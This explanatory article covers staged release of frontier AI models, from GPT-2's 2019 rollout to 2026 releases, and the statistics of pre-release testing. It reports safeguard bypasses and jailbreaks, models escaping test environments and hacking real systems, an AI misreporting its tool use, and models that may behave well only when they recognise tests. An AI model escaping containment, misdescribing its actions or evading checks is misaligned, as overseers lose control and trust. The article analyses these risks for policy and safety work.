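# Staged release of frontier AI systems

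## What is released, to whom, and what can be held back

Staged release means making a new AI system available narrowly at first and more widely later. People mostly use the term for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. A company might begin with a weaker version, with a few dozen chosen customers, or with some functions switched off. It then uses the time to look for problems, or to let other people prepare for what the system can do. What a company can hold back depends on how the model reaches people.

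### How a model reaches people

A trained model is stored as a large file of weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts and that turn an input into an output. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. Everyone else has only the access that the holder of the file chooses to give.

The first users of a new model are the company's own staff. Before the November launch described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's engineers were already using the new models for software migrations that they could not otherwise have finished. Zach Stein-Perlman's blog post *Staged release* distinguishes deployment, which includes use inside the company, from release, which requires users outside it. The engineers' use was therefore deployment but not release. A company can stage its releases carefully while its own staff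 use the full model for months.

Outside testers usually get access next. In the weeks before Fable 5 came out in June 2026, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations joined Anthropic's own teams in trying to break the model's safeguards, which are measures that limit harmful use, such as training the model to refuse, automatic filters, monitoring and account checks. They spent thousands of hours on this, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 has a less common safeguard that sends risky questions to a weaker model. This happens in under 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

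Most people use a model through the developer's own app. Other companies' software can send requests to the model on the developer's servers through an API (application programming interface). A travel agency's website, for example, can pass a customer's question to the model and display the answer. API customers can often do more than app users. Some APIs allow fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the customer's own data. A clinic might fine-tune a model on its old case notes so that it drafts new ones in the same form. Customers can also build scaffolding, which is software around the model that lets it act in many steps. Scaffolding that calls the model repeatedly and gives it a web browser and a calendar can let it book a whole trip. A model has reached general availability once any ordinary customer can use it, for example by selecting it in an app with a paid monthly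 subscription.

The remaining option is to publish the weights. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own or rented machines, and fine-tune it without asking permission. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 were released this way. Many people call such models open source, but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "open-weight" because the developers usually keep the training code and data to themselves. Publishing the weights lets a university study a large model it could never afford to train, a small team adapt one to a language the big companies neglect, and a hospital use one while keeping patient records on its own computers.

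### Hosted access and downloaded weights

When a company releases a model through an app or an API, it keeps control of the model file. Each use is a new request that the company can answer or decline, and it can change which requests it accepts at any time.

A developer that hosts its own model can withdraw it from all users after release, as Anthropic did in June 2026. On June 12 the company received a US government order to keep all foreign nationals away from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched both models off for everyone. By its own description, Fable 5 was then deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A US official confirmed to reporters that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's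 *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Fable 5 came back on July 1 with a new filter, which blocked the technique that had prompted the order in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Customers received the repaired version without having to install anything.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what the host of a model can do after launch: watch how people use it, limit the rate of requests, spot odd activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and retire the model. A developer loses all of these powers over a downloaded copy. Sites such as Hugging Face, where developers post their models, can take a file down, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual misusers. A determined one will find another copy. The developer can publish a fix, but nobody has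 to install it. Removing the safeguards is also cheap. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing.

Developers must do all their checking before they release open weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as an example. Before publishing the model's weights in August 2025, OpenAI tested it for practical laboratory knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. It scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological risk but went ahead with it.

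A company that withdraws API access can prevent future use of a model as long as no one else has the weights, but it can't take back what people already got from the model. If an attacker used Fable 5 to find a flaw in a bank's software on June 10, the attacker still knew about the flaw on June 13. Users can also collect a model's answers and train another model to imitate it. The weights can also leak. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers, planning to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted launch.

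### Four things a company can stage

A hypothetical company has a new model, Heron, that is very good at writing software and therefore at finding security holes in it. The company wants to start releasing Heron in January and finish in June. It has at least four ways to do this, and they differ considerably in what an attacker could do in the meantime.

The company can release a weaker version first. It trains a small Heron alongside the full one, then releases the small one to everyone in January and the full one in June. The original case is OpenAI's staged release of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019. Until June, both attackers and people who would use the full model for good have only the weaker one.

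The developer can instead expand the group of users in stages. In January the full version of Heron goes to forty organisations, such as browser makers, banks and hospital networks, and in June it becomes generally available. The attacker has no access until June, unless a careless or dishonest employee at one of the forty organisations provides it.

If the company stages the functions, everyone gets the full Heron in January, but only in a chat window. Fine-tuning is off, Heron cannot use other programs, and the number of messages per hour is capped. The attacker can ask anything the safeguards allow, but has to copy each answer into other programs by hand. It is unclear how much a company can withhold this way. One commenter on *Staged release* noted that users, not the company, normally build the scaffolding. Another replied that an app-only launch, or an API with rate limits and monitoring,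 would still prevent some kinds of scaffolding.

Finally, a company can hold back the weights. In January it opens the full Heron, with all its functions, to anyone through the API, and in June it publishes the weights online. The attacker can use the whole model from January, but only on the company's servers, where the company can monitor its use. From June the attacker can run it privately. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did something like this on a much shorter schedule in July 2026. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) lists in its references a release announcement from that month and the publication of the weights on July 27.

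Some mistakes in June would also be easier to reverse than others. If the company regrets opening Heron to everyone or switching on fine-tuning, it can go back to the January arrangement by evening, but it cannot take back published weights. A company can combine the four approaches, and the combination determines how much it can undo. OpenAI staged GPT-2 by strength, but it released each version as a download, so it could not reverse any of the stages.

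Developers commonly give some users a less restricted version of a model, which may not be staged release. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are the same underlying model. The public gets it with strong safeguards, and a small group of vetted organisations gets it with some of those safeguards lifted. If the company never intends to lift them for everyone, this is tiered access, in which different users have different versions indefinitely. Heron could easily be both. It would be staged because the public waits until June, and tiered because the forty organisations keep a version with looser filters after that.

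### The gradient and structured access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) supplies some of the field's vocabulary. It replaces the choice between "open" and "closed" with a six-level scale, based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. The levels are: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted (an app), API, downloadable, and fully open, where the training data and code are also public. More open release makes a system easier for outsiders to audit and study, but its risks become harder for the developer to control. More closed release concentrates power in the few companies that can afford to build such systems. At several levels, a developer can also choose to "gate" access, so that only selected users get it.

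Staged release differs from the other five levels on this scale because it describes how access to a system changes, while they describe how accessible the system is at a given point. Solaiman defines it as release in stages over a predetermined time, and notes that GPT-2, which the paper classifies as "staged", might by 2023 count as downloadable. Bengio and colleagues leave staging off their similar seven-level scale, but mention it elsewhere as a strategy of releasing models to progressively larger groups. That description fits a Heron that goes to forty organisations first, but not the small Heron that everyone gets in January.

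The other term is structured access. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, starts from the fact that a model is both information, which people can copy and share, and a tool, which they can use without seeing how it works inside. A developer can therefore let people use the tool while withholding the information. This requires two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system, for what and how, whether through software filters or vetting of applicants. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from removing the use controls or building a copy without them.

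Withholding part of the information needed to run a model cannot limit people to good uses of it. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers who worried about its offensive replies. They published the model but withheld the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Some users then couldn't get any text from it, while others found substitute code online and got it fully working.

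By this standard, OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved customers reached through an API, is an early case of structured access. GPT-2, the textbook example of staged release, doesn't qualify, because its smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless uses, and nothing stopped people from modifying them. Structured access can also happen without staged release, since a company could keep a model behind an API permanently and never widen access. An obvious objection to structured access is that it leaves a great deal of power with developers. Shevlane accepts that it could, but replies that governments can set the rules for access, and that publishing a model lets each user use it freely but gives them no say in how anybody else does.

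### Why the subject returned in 2026

Few people outside AI policy had much reason to care about staged release until models became good enough at hacking for companies, and then the US government, to restrict their launches. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small set of partners. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, reported that the model had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Less than three months later, the company released a version to the public, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's earlier position that no existing safeguards were good enough. The shutdown of June 12 followed within days. Washington also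 asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up.

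Most of these staged releases restricted who could use a model, whereas the GPT-2 release, which gave the practice its name, limited how strong a version everyone could have. Withholding fine-tuning or the weights is another kind of restriction. All of these releases start limited and widen, but they keep different things from different people, and only some can be undone. It is unclear whether they are similar enough to count as one practice, and so whether evidence about one kind applies to the others.

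## Releasing weaker versions first

GPT-2, the text generator that gave staged release its name in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters in its largest version. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue any opening with about a page of mostly coherent prose. On familiar topics such as Brexit, it produced reasonable text about half the time, but it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version, but also withheld the training code and the dataset.

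When it made that decision in February, OpenAI had no schedule for releasing the rest. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. According to MIT Technology Review, the company moved only in May from withholding the model to what it called a staged release, with increasingly large versions leading up to the full one.

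| Month in 2019 | Parameters released | Share of full size | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Published the technical paper |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Shared the two larger models with partners and published sample outputs from all four |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Published a technical report and a model-sharing agreement |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Published a model for detecting GPT-2's text |

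OpenAI's early announcements give slightly lower counts for the first three models (117, 345 and 762 million), but they are the same models.

### How the stages worked

OpenAI released one size of the model and watched for a few months to see whether anyone misused it. Meanwhile, it gave outside researchers access to the larger, unreleased models so they could measure how convincing or detectable the text was. Then it decided whether to release the next size. Because people could download each released version, OpenAI couldn't withdraw it if problems emerged and could only hold back the next one. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says the delay was also meant to give time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society get used to large language models.

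By August four institutions were studying the larger models. Cornell University was studying whether readers believe machine-written disinformation, and a terrorism centre at the Middlebury Institute was studying how extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon was developing tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin was checking whether software could still recognise text from fine-tuned versions of GPT-2.

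OpenAI said that month that a partner's finding, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change its plan to release the largest one. In May it had listed factors it weighed in such decisions, including how easily each size produces coherent text, how much work a human still has to do, how soon others would publish something similar, and how much demand existed for good uses. It gave no numbers for these factors, so nobody could tell in advance which result would have stopped the release.

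### What OpenAI and its partners found

Two Cornell researchers, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, tested whether people believed news articles written with GPT-2. In one group, 72% judged the articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. To imitate a disinformation campaign, a person generated the samples and picked which ones to show readers, so the 72% reflects that person's selection as well as the model's writing. OpenAI said in August that results like this made it more cautious about releasing language models.

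The Cornell team also compared the model sizes. Readers gave text from the 355-million-parameter model an average credibility score of 6.07 out of 10. The 774-million-parameter model scored 6.72 and the full model 6.91.

OpenAI built its own detector, which recognised about 95% of the full model's text, and judged that this was too low to rely on alone. It had estimated in August that a working system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Accuracy must be this high because most of the text such a system checks is written by people. On a website with a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, a detector that is wrong about 5% of posts of either kind would catch 9,500 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 human ones, so about five in six of its flags would be false. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag 9,990 machine-written posts and 990 human ones.

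OpenAI also found that text from larger models was harder to detect, but that detectors trained on such text became more accurate. It gave help with detection as a reason for publishing the full model in November. It accepted that publishing the detector would also help people evade it.

The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts from four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and produced synthetic propaganda for each. Automatic detectors did poorly on it, though they could still give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. The study showed that extremists could use GPT-2 this way, and OpenAI relied on monitoring to find out whether any did. It saw some people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but reported in November that it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

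### The step from 6.72 to 6.91

OpenAI said it was more inclined to release the full model because the gain in its Cornell credibility score over the 774-million-parameter version seemed low. The model had roughly doubled in size at each of the last two steps, but the score rose by 0.65 the first time and only 0.19 the second. If a model half the size has been public for three months without visible harm, and the full one is barely more convincing, releasing the full one should add little risk.

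OpenAI's full report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), gives about 200 respondents for each model and reports no statistically significant difference between the two largest. The true gap might have been zero, but a study of that size could also have missed a real difference. If individual scores typically varied by about two points around the average (a guess for illustration), the results would fit a true gap anywhere from slightly below zero to nearly 0.6, which is almost as big as the previous step.

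The danger of a text generator also depends on how easily it produces usable text, not just on how credible that text is. OpenAI had said in May that the 355-million-parameter model produced coherent text less easily than the full one. This matters to someone running a fake news site, who has to throw away the failed drafts. If the full model needs two attempts per usable article and a smaller one needs four, their finished articles could score the same for credibility, but the full model's would take half the work.

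The case for releasing weaker versions first also depends on harm growing smoothly as models get stronger, so that a weaker model gives some warning of what the next will do. That was plausible for GPT-2's prose, but it has failed badly for hacking. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 made several hundred attempts to turn flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working attacks, and succeeded twice. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Claude Mythos Preview, which it restricted in April 2026, the model produced 181 working attacks, according to figures Willison quotes. Months of watching the public use Opus 4.6 would have given little reason to expect this.

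Anthropic found the jump by testing the stronger model directly. The most useful GPT-2 evidence, the score of 6.91, also came from researchers who had access to the full model. They could have produced it even if OpenAI had never released the smaller models to the public.

The public stages could add evidence about real use, but that evidence is useful only if misuse is visible. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* describes monitoring that covered public forums. A spammer running a downloaded model at home has no reason to post about it there, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. If you think there is a 50% chance that someone is misusing the model, and you would notice misuse only one time in ten, seeing none should lower your estimate to about 47%.

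### Rivals and critics

Holding back a model also does little good if somebody else publishes an equivalent. OpenAI knew in February that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2. It hoped to limit how many organisations could initially do so, and to give the field more time to discuss the consequences.

For about six months most of the field went along with this. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-size version. Hugging Face decided against releasing the large model. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built GROVER, a similar system for writing news, and withheld its larger versions. The startup AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its generator. Meanwhile, NVIDIA had trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the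 one OpenAI was withholding.

This restraint depended on every group making the same choice, and not all of them did. Connor Leahy, a student who had replicated GPT-2, decided not to publish his copy, but the makers of another replication, OpenGPT-2, published theirs. GROVER's developers also argued for release. By November other developers had released larger language models, and OpenAI said it was sticking to its original plan to give the field a complete test case to learn from. It is therefore hard to tell how much the Cornell scores mattered. Even if they had been worrying, withholding GPT-2 by then would have kept little from a determined attacker.

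Some researchers accused OpenAI at the time of exaggerating the danger for publicity. Others objected that withholding the model obstructed research, because outsiders could not properly check OpenAI's results or build on them. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), posted on the site of the teaching group fast.ai the day after the announcement, set out the case for releasing the model, a case that its author thought had received too little careful attention. The author did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released it, but argued that judging malicious uses takes people from several disciplines who know the history of those fields.

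OpenAI partly addressed the concern about research by giving scientists material to study. They had the paper and the small model from the start, and from May they also had about 250,000 sample texts per model and setting. Selected partners could use the larger models. This helped people studying detection or bias, but anyone who wanted to examine the full model's internals still had to become a partner or wait. To the wider objection, OpenAI replied that AI researchers would eventually have to work out norms for publishing risky work, as researchers in biotechnology and computer security had been doing for years, and that it was better to start with an experiment.

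The publicity charge returned in 2026, when *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI site, said that Anthropic's caution over Mythos had elements of a publicity stunt, as OpenAI's earlier strategy had. The article pointed out that a company with the best model loses little by creating a buzz while it prepares to launch. It also acknowledged that the caution might be justified. A company can benefit from the attention and still be right about the risk, so the charge is mostly a reason to seek independent evidence.

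### Small steps from one model to the next

OpenAI had trained all four sizes of GPT-2 before it began the staged release. It later applied a similar idea to successive generations of models and called it iterative deployment. The company releases each new model fairly soon after finishing it, so that people, businesses and governments can adjust to each small increase in AI's abilities before the next one. Here the weaker version is the current model, and the stronger one may not have been trained yet.

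A company that already has the strong model can choose how big each step is, as OpenAI did when it picked sizes between 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Under iterative deployment, the size of the step depends on how much better the next model turns out to be, and the company has no stronger model to lend to researchers for comparison. But a company that hosts its models can see how people use its best one, and it learns far more from this than OpenAI did from reading forums in 2019.

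Small steps help only if people have enough time to adjust between them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer, and that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 announcement of GPT-2, a finished model whose publication he and his colleagues slowed. His 2026 proposal would slow the development of new models, since releasing models promptly does not help people adjust if the models improve faster than people can respond.

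### Trying the safeguards on a weaker model

Developers can also use a weaker model to test the safeguards that a stronger one will need. This was impossible with GPT-2, which people downloaded, but Anthropic can do it because it hosts its models. In April 2026, it announced that it would give Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and test new safeguards on an upcoming Opus model that posed less risk. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped eventually to release other models of the same class once the safeguards could block their most dangerous outputs.

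The trial began on April 16 with Claude Opus 4.7. During training, Anthropic had experimented with making the model worse at hacking specifically, and it launched the model with filters that detect and block risky cybersecurity requests. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, the filters on its Opus and Sonnet models cover requests with almost no legitimate use, such as writing ransomware, and requests that are also part of a security professional's job, such as exploiting a vulnerability. Professionals could apply to a verification programme to do the second kind of work. Anthropic said it would use what it learned to work towards a broad release of Mythos-class models, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported.

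The filters soon blocked requests from harmless users. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which draws on reporting by The Register, describes more than 30 complaints in April about blocked requests. In one case, reported on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, the filter blocked a user who was building a work scheduler for an industrial assembly line. A reply in the thread, *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, explained that the filter reads the whole conversation and the code, so an innocent message can trigger it. The reply suggested switching to Opus 4.6.

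Attackers blocked by the new filters could go back to Opus 4.6 and lose little. Anthropic noted in June that Opus 4.6 had no filters that blocked hacking requests, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged the two models similar in hacking ability. The trial could therefore show Anthropic how often the filters interfered with ordinary work, but it was a poor test of how they would hold up against skilled attackers, who would have a much stronger reason to break the filters on a Mythos-class model.

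Less than eight weeks later, on June 9, Anthropic judged its safeguards good enough and released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to the public. It said it had been improving the safeguards for months, but did not say how much the Opus 4.7 trial had contributed. The new filters extended earlier ones to cover more, and Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before launch. It also chose to accept more false alarms, so Fable 5's filters block many requests that are probably harmless in order to leave a wider margin around the dangerous ones.

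The better evidence that these safeguards worked came from attacks on Fable 5 itself. The model refused every harmful request about hacking that an outside partner sent it, both with and without 30 publicly known techniques for getting around safeguards. The partner found its safeguards more robust than those of any other model tested, including Opus 4.7. Testers in an external bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which is a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

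Three days after launch, the US government issued the order that led Anthropic to switch Fable 5 off. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic tested the same tasks on other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. If those results are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. The same bypass on Opus 4.7 would probably have attracted little attention, because a user who got past that model's filter gained only Opus-level hacking ability. A trial on a weaker model can help a company tune its filters, but it cannot show how a government will react when someone gets past them on a stronger model.

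After trying out filters on Opus 4.7 for a stronger model to come, Anthropic has also moved safeguards in the other direction, giving Opus 5.5 protections it had already used on a stronger model. By September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the public could use the updated Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* describes the cheaper model that followed as matching Fable 5.1 on most work, and as the first Opus to launch with a similar class of safeguards.

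## Testing on a small group and deciding when to widen

A company can also give the strong model itself to a small group, watch what goes wrong, and widen access once it has fixed the problems. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes Google's published sequence for doing this. Google tests a model internally, then gives it to trusted testers outside the company, then opens it to a small share of its users, such as those on Gemini Ultra. It may also add countries and languages in phases, and it requires further testing before a product reaches anyone under 18. Google follows the sequence only "as appropriate", so it can skip steps.

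Most of what outsiders know about staged releases comes from companies' own descriptions, and many companies don't publish any. Wan and colleagues scored 13 developers on how much they disclose about their main models, and only seven disclosed the stages of a release.

### What happens at each step

A company's staff get access to a new model first, and the company can stage that access too. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic delayed full internal use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Testing inside a company can still harm people outside it. Johnson also says that over the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies had escaped their internal test environments, and some had hacked into real systems while trying to complete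 a task.

Outside testers use the model for their own work and find problems that staff would not think to look for. Suppose the makers of Heron, the hypothetical coding model, give a group of organisations access and log each session's request, Heron's answer, every program it ran and whether a filter blocked anything. A hospital network reports that Heron deleted the backups when asked to tidy up a server. Engineers search the logs and find three similar cases.

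A company that finds a problem during the trial can change the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) within hours. Adjusting a filter might take days, and retraining the model might take weeks. Retraining also produces a somewhat different model, so the earlier trouble-free sessions are weaker evidence of how it will behave, and the company may have to repeat part of the trial.

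Google (2026) says that after launch it monitors usage logs, feedback it requests from users, and reports from social media and trusted partners. A company may see less of its trusted partners' use than of the public's. When Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) studied misbehaviour in ChatGPT for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they excluded conversations from business customers, API users and anyone who had not agreed to let OpenAI learn from their chats. If a bank tests Heron under a contract that keeps its data private, the developer will learn about many problems only if the bank reports them.

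Finally, someone must decide whether to widen access. The condition a company must meet first is called the gate. At Google, a committee called the Launch Review forum approves model releases.

### How much a trouble-free trial proves

A kind of failure that never appears in a trial may still happen at a low rate. If it happens independently in each session with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance drops to 5% when pn is about 3, so after n sessions without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

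If 50 organisations each run 1,000 sessions a day for 14 days, they produce 700,000 sessions. If none of those sessions fails, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3/700,000, or about 4.3 per million. A service with a billion sessions a day could still have about 4,300 failures daily. Opening the model to 1% of that service's traffic would give 10 million sessions a day, and one day without a failure would lower the limit to 0.3 per million.

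| Trial with no failures | Sessions | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Daily failures still possible at a billion sessions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 organisations for 14 days | 700,000 | 4.3 per million | 4,300 |
| 1% of traffic for 1 day | 10 million | 0.3 per million | 300 |
| 1% of traffic for 14 days | 140 million | 0.021 per million | 21 |
| 10% of traffic for 14 days | 1.4 billion | 0.0021 per million | 2 |

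These are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero. Whether a company can accept 21 failures a day also depends on how harmful they are. Twenty-one rude answers would hardly matter, but 21 sets of working instructions for a nerve agent would be a disaster.

Testing for longer with the 50 organisations could not replace the 1% rollout, because they would need 2,800 days, more than seven years, to reach 140 million sessions. But their trial limits how badly the next step can go. If Heron's true failure rate were 4.3 per million, the first day of a 1% rollout would bring about 43 failures, compared with 4,300 if the company opened Heron to everyone. The company would very probably notice some of the 43 and could stop there.

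All of this assumes the company spots every failure. If it notices only one in ten, the limit is ten times higher, or 43 per million for the 50 organisations. The rule also assumes sessions are independent, which they often aren't. If each organisation has Heron do the same automated job 1,000 times a day, the trial is closer to 50 tests than to 700,000, and the upper limit for 50 tests is about 6%.

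Outsiders usually can't do this calculation because they don't know n. Wan and colleagues found that no developer published detailed usage figures for its main model. Only Amazon and IBM disclosed how many outside users had special access.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Counting only failures loses information, because a session that nearly went wrong is counted the same as one that was never at risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, describes a way to use the near misses. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same request might get a refusal 9,999 times and dangerous instructions once. The researchers call the chance of the bad answer the request's elicitation probability. They measure it for every request in a test set, then extrapolate from the ten highest values to the highest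 probability they would expect in a much larger set.

The extrapolation uses a pattern from the statistics of extreme values. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one request in n exceeds. For large n, −log₁₀ Q(n) tends to shrink by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst request in 100 gets the bad answer one time in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 gets it one time in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Then −log₁₀ Q(n) has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third, the worst request in 10,000 will get the bad answer about one time in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about one time in 60. The developer can therefore predict that someone who repeats the right request will soon get the bad answer, even if testing produced no failures.

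To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a sample of 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Of all their forecasts of the worst request, 34% were too low, which is the more dangerous error because it gives the developer false confidence.

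The paper's largest jump from test to deployment was a factor of about 1,000. Going from Heron's 700,000 trial sessions to one day at a billion sessions is a factor of about 1,400, and going to a full year at that rate is a factor of about 500,000. The paper also drew its test and deployment requests from the same source, so it did not check what happens when real users ask for different things.

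The method did badly in a later test on real messages. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to user messages marked as toxic, to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. Forecasts can be too low because risk climbs faster among the worst requests than a straight line predicts, or because the test set lacks some rare and dangerous kind of request. If one request in 100,000 is of that kind, a test of 1,000 will probably contain none, and extrapolating from the other requests will not reveal it. The paper proposed training the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 and about 60.

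*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to measure the risk of a single request with fewer samples. Researchers sample answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, in which bad answers are common, and then reweight the results to estimate how often the real model would give them. With 500 samples they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no answer that rare about 95% of the time. The method does not predict which requests people will send.

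In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply, and had the new model write one instead. They counted how often the new replies contained misbehaviour and compared this with the rate after launch. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

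Replaying conversations also helps with the problem that models can often recognise most laboratory tests as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with almost all traditional evaluations. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass the traditional evaluations and then misbehave with users.

The forecasts did worse for GPT-5.4, the only release for which the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the results. Overall, they found no evidence that their method beat assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. The largest error was for what they call calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser tool to do sums while presenting this as a search. They predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of that error seems to have come from differences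 between the simulation and the conditions in which the model actually ran. OpenAI thinks it can reduce these differences.

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. That limit is roughly the same as the 50-organisation trial's, and a developer can use the method before anyone outside the company has used the model. But old conversations can't show how people will use an ability that the old model lacked. For Heron, which is far better than its predecessors at finding security holes, those new uses are the main worry.

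Researchers have since tried to study rarer behaviour. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that estimates the probability of rare behaviour by moving in steps towards worse cases and combining the probability of each step. It worked on 12 models for replies that use excessive computing resources, but the estimates varied substantially with the model and the assumed mix of prompts. *PosteriorBench*, a benchmark published in November 2026, compares ways of generating realistic examples of rare misbehaviour. None of the earlier training methods it covers beat simply sampling until enough real examples turn up and then fine-tuning the model on them. That approach requires behaviour common enough to find by sampling.

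### Why vetted testers reveal little about misuse

A company vets its first users, as OpenAI did for the limited preview of GPT-5.6, partly to keep out anyone who might misuse the model. The trial therefore leaves out the people whose behaviour the company most needs to know about.

Suppose one person in 100,000 would use Heron to break into other people's systems. If the 50 organisations have 200 users each, the trial has 10,000 users. Even a random group of that size would probably include no such person, and vetting makes including one even less likely. Among 500 million members of the public, there would be 5,000 such people. Running the trial for a year would lower the limit that the 3/n rule gives for how often vetted users misuse Heron, but that limit would not apply to anyone else.

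Vetted users may also have a different version of the model. Anthropic's partners used Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted, so their work could not show how well the stricter filters on Fable 5 would resist an attacker. A vetted group is much better at finding accidents. For example, a bank will soon notice if Heron breaks its payment software.

Companies partly make up for the lack of attackers in a small test group by paying people to attack the system. These testers can find an attack, but the company still won't know how many people will try one after release, or what they will think of given months to work on it. Fable 5's bug-bounty testers found no universal jailbreak, yet Amazon's researchers soon found a narrower way around its filters.

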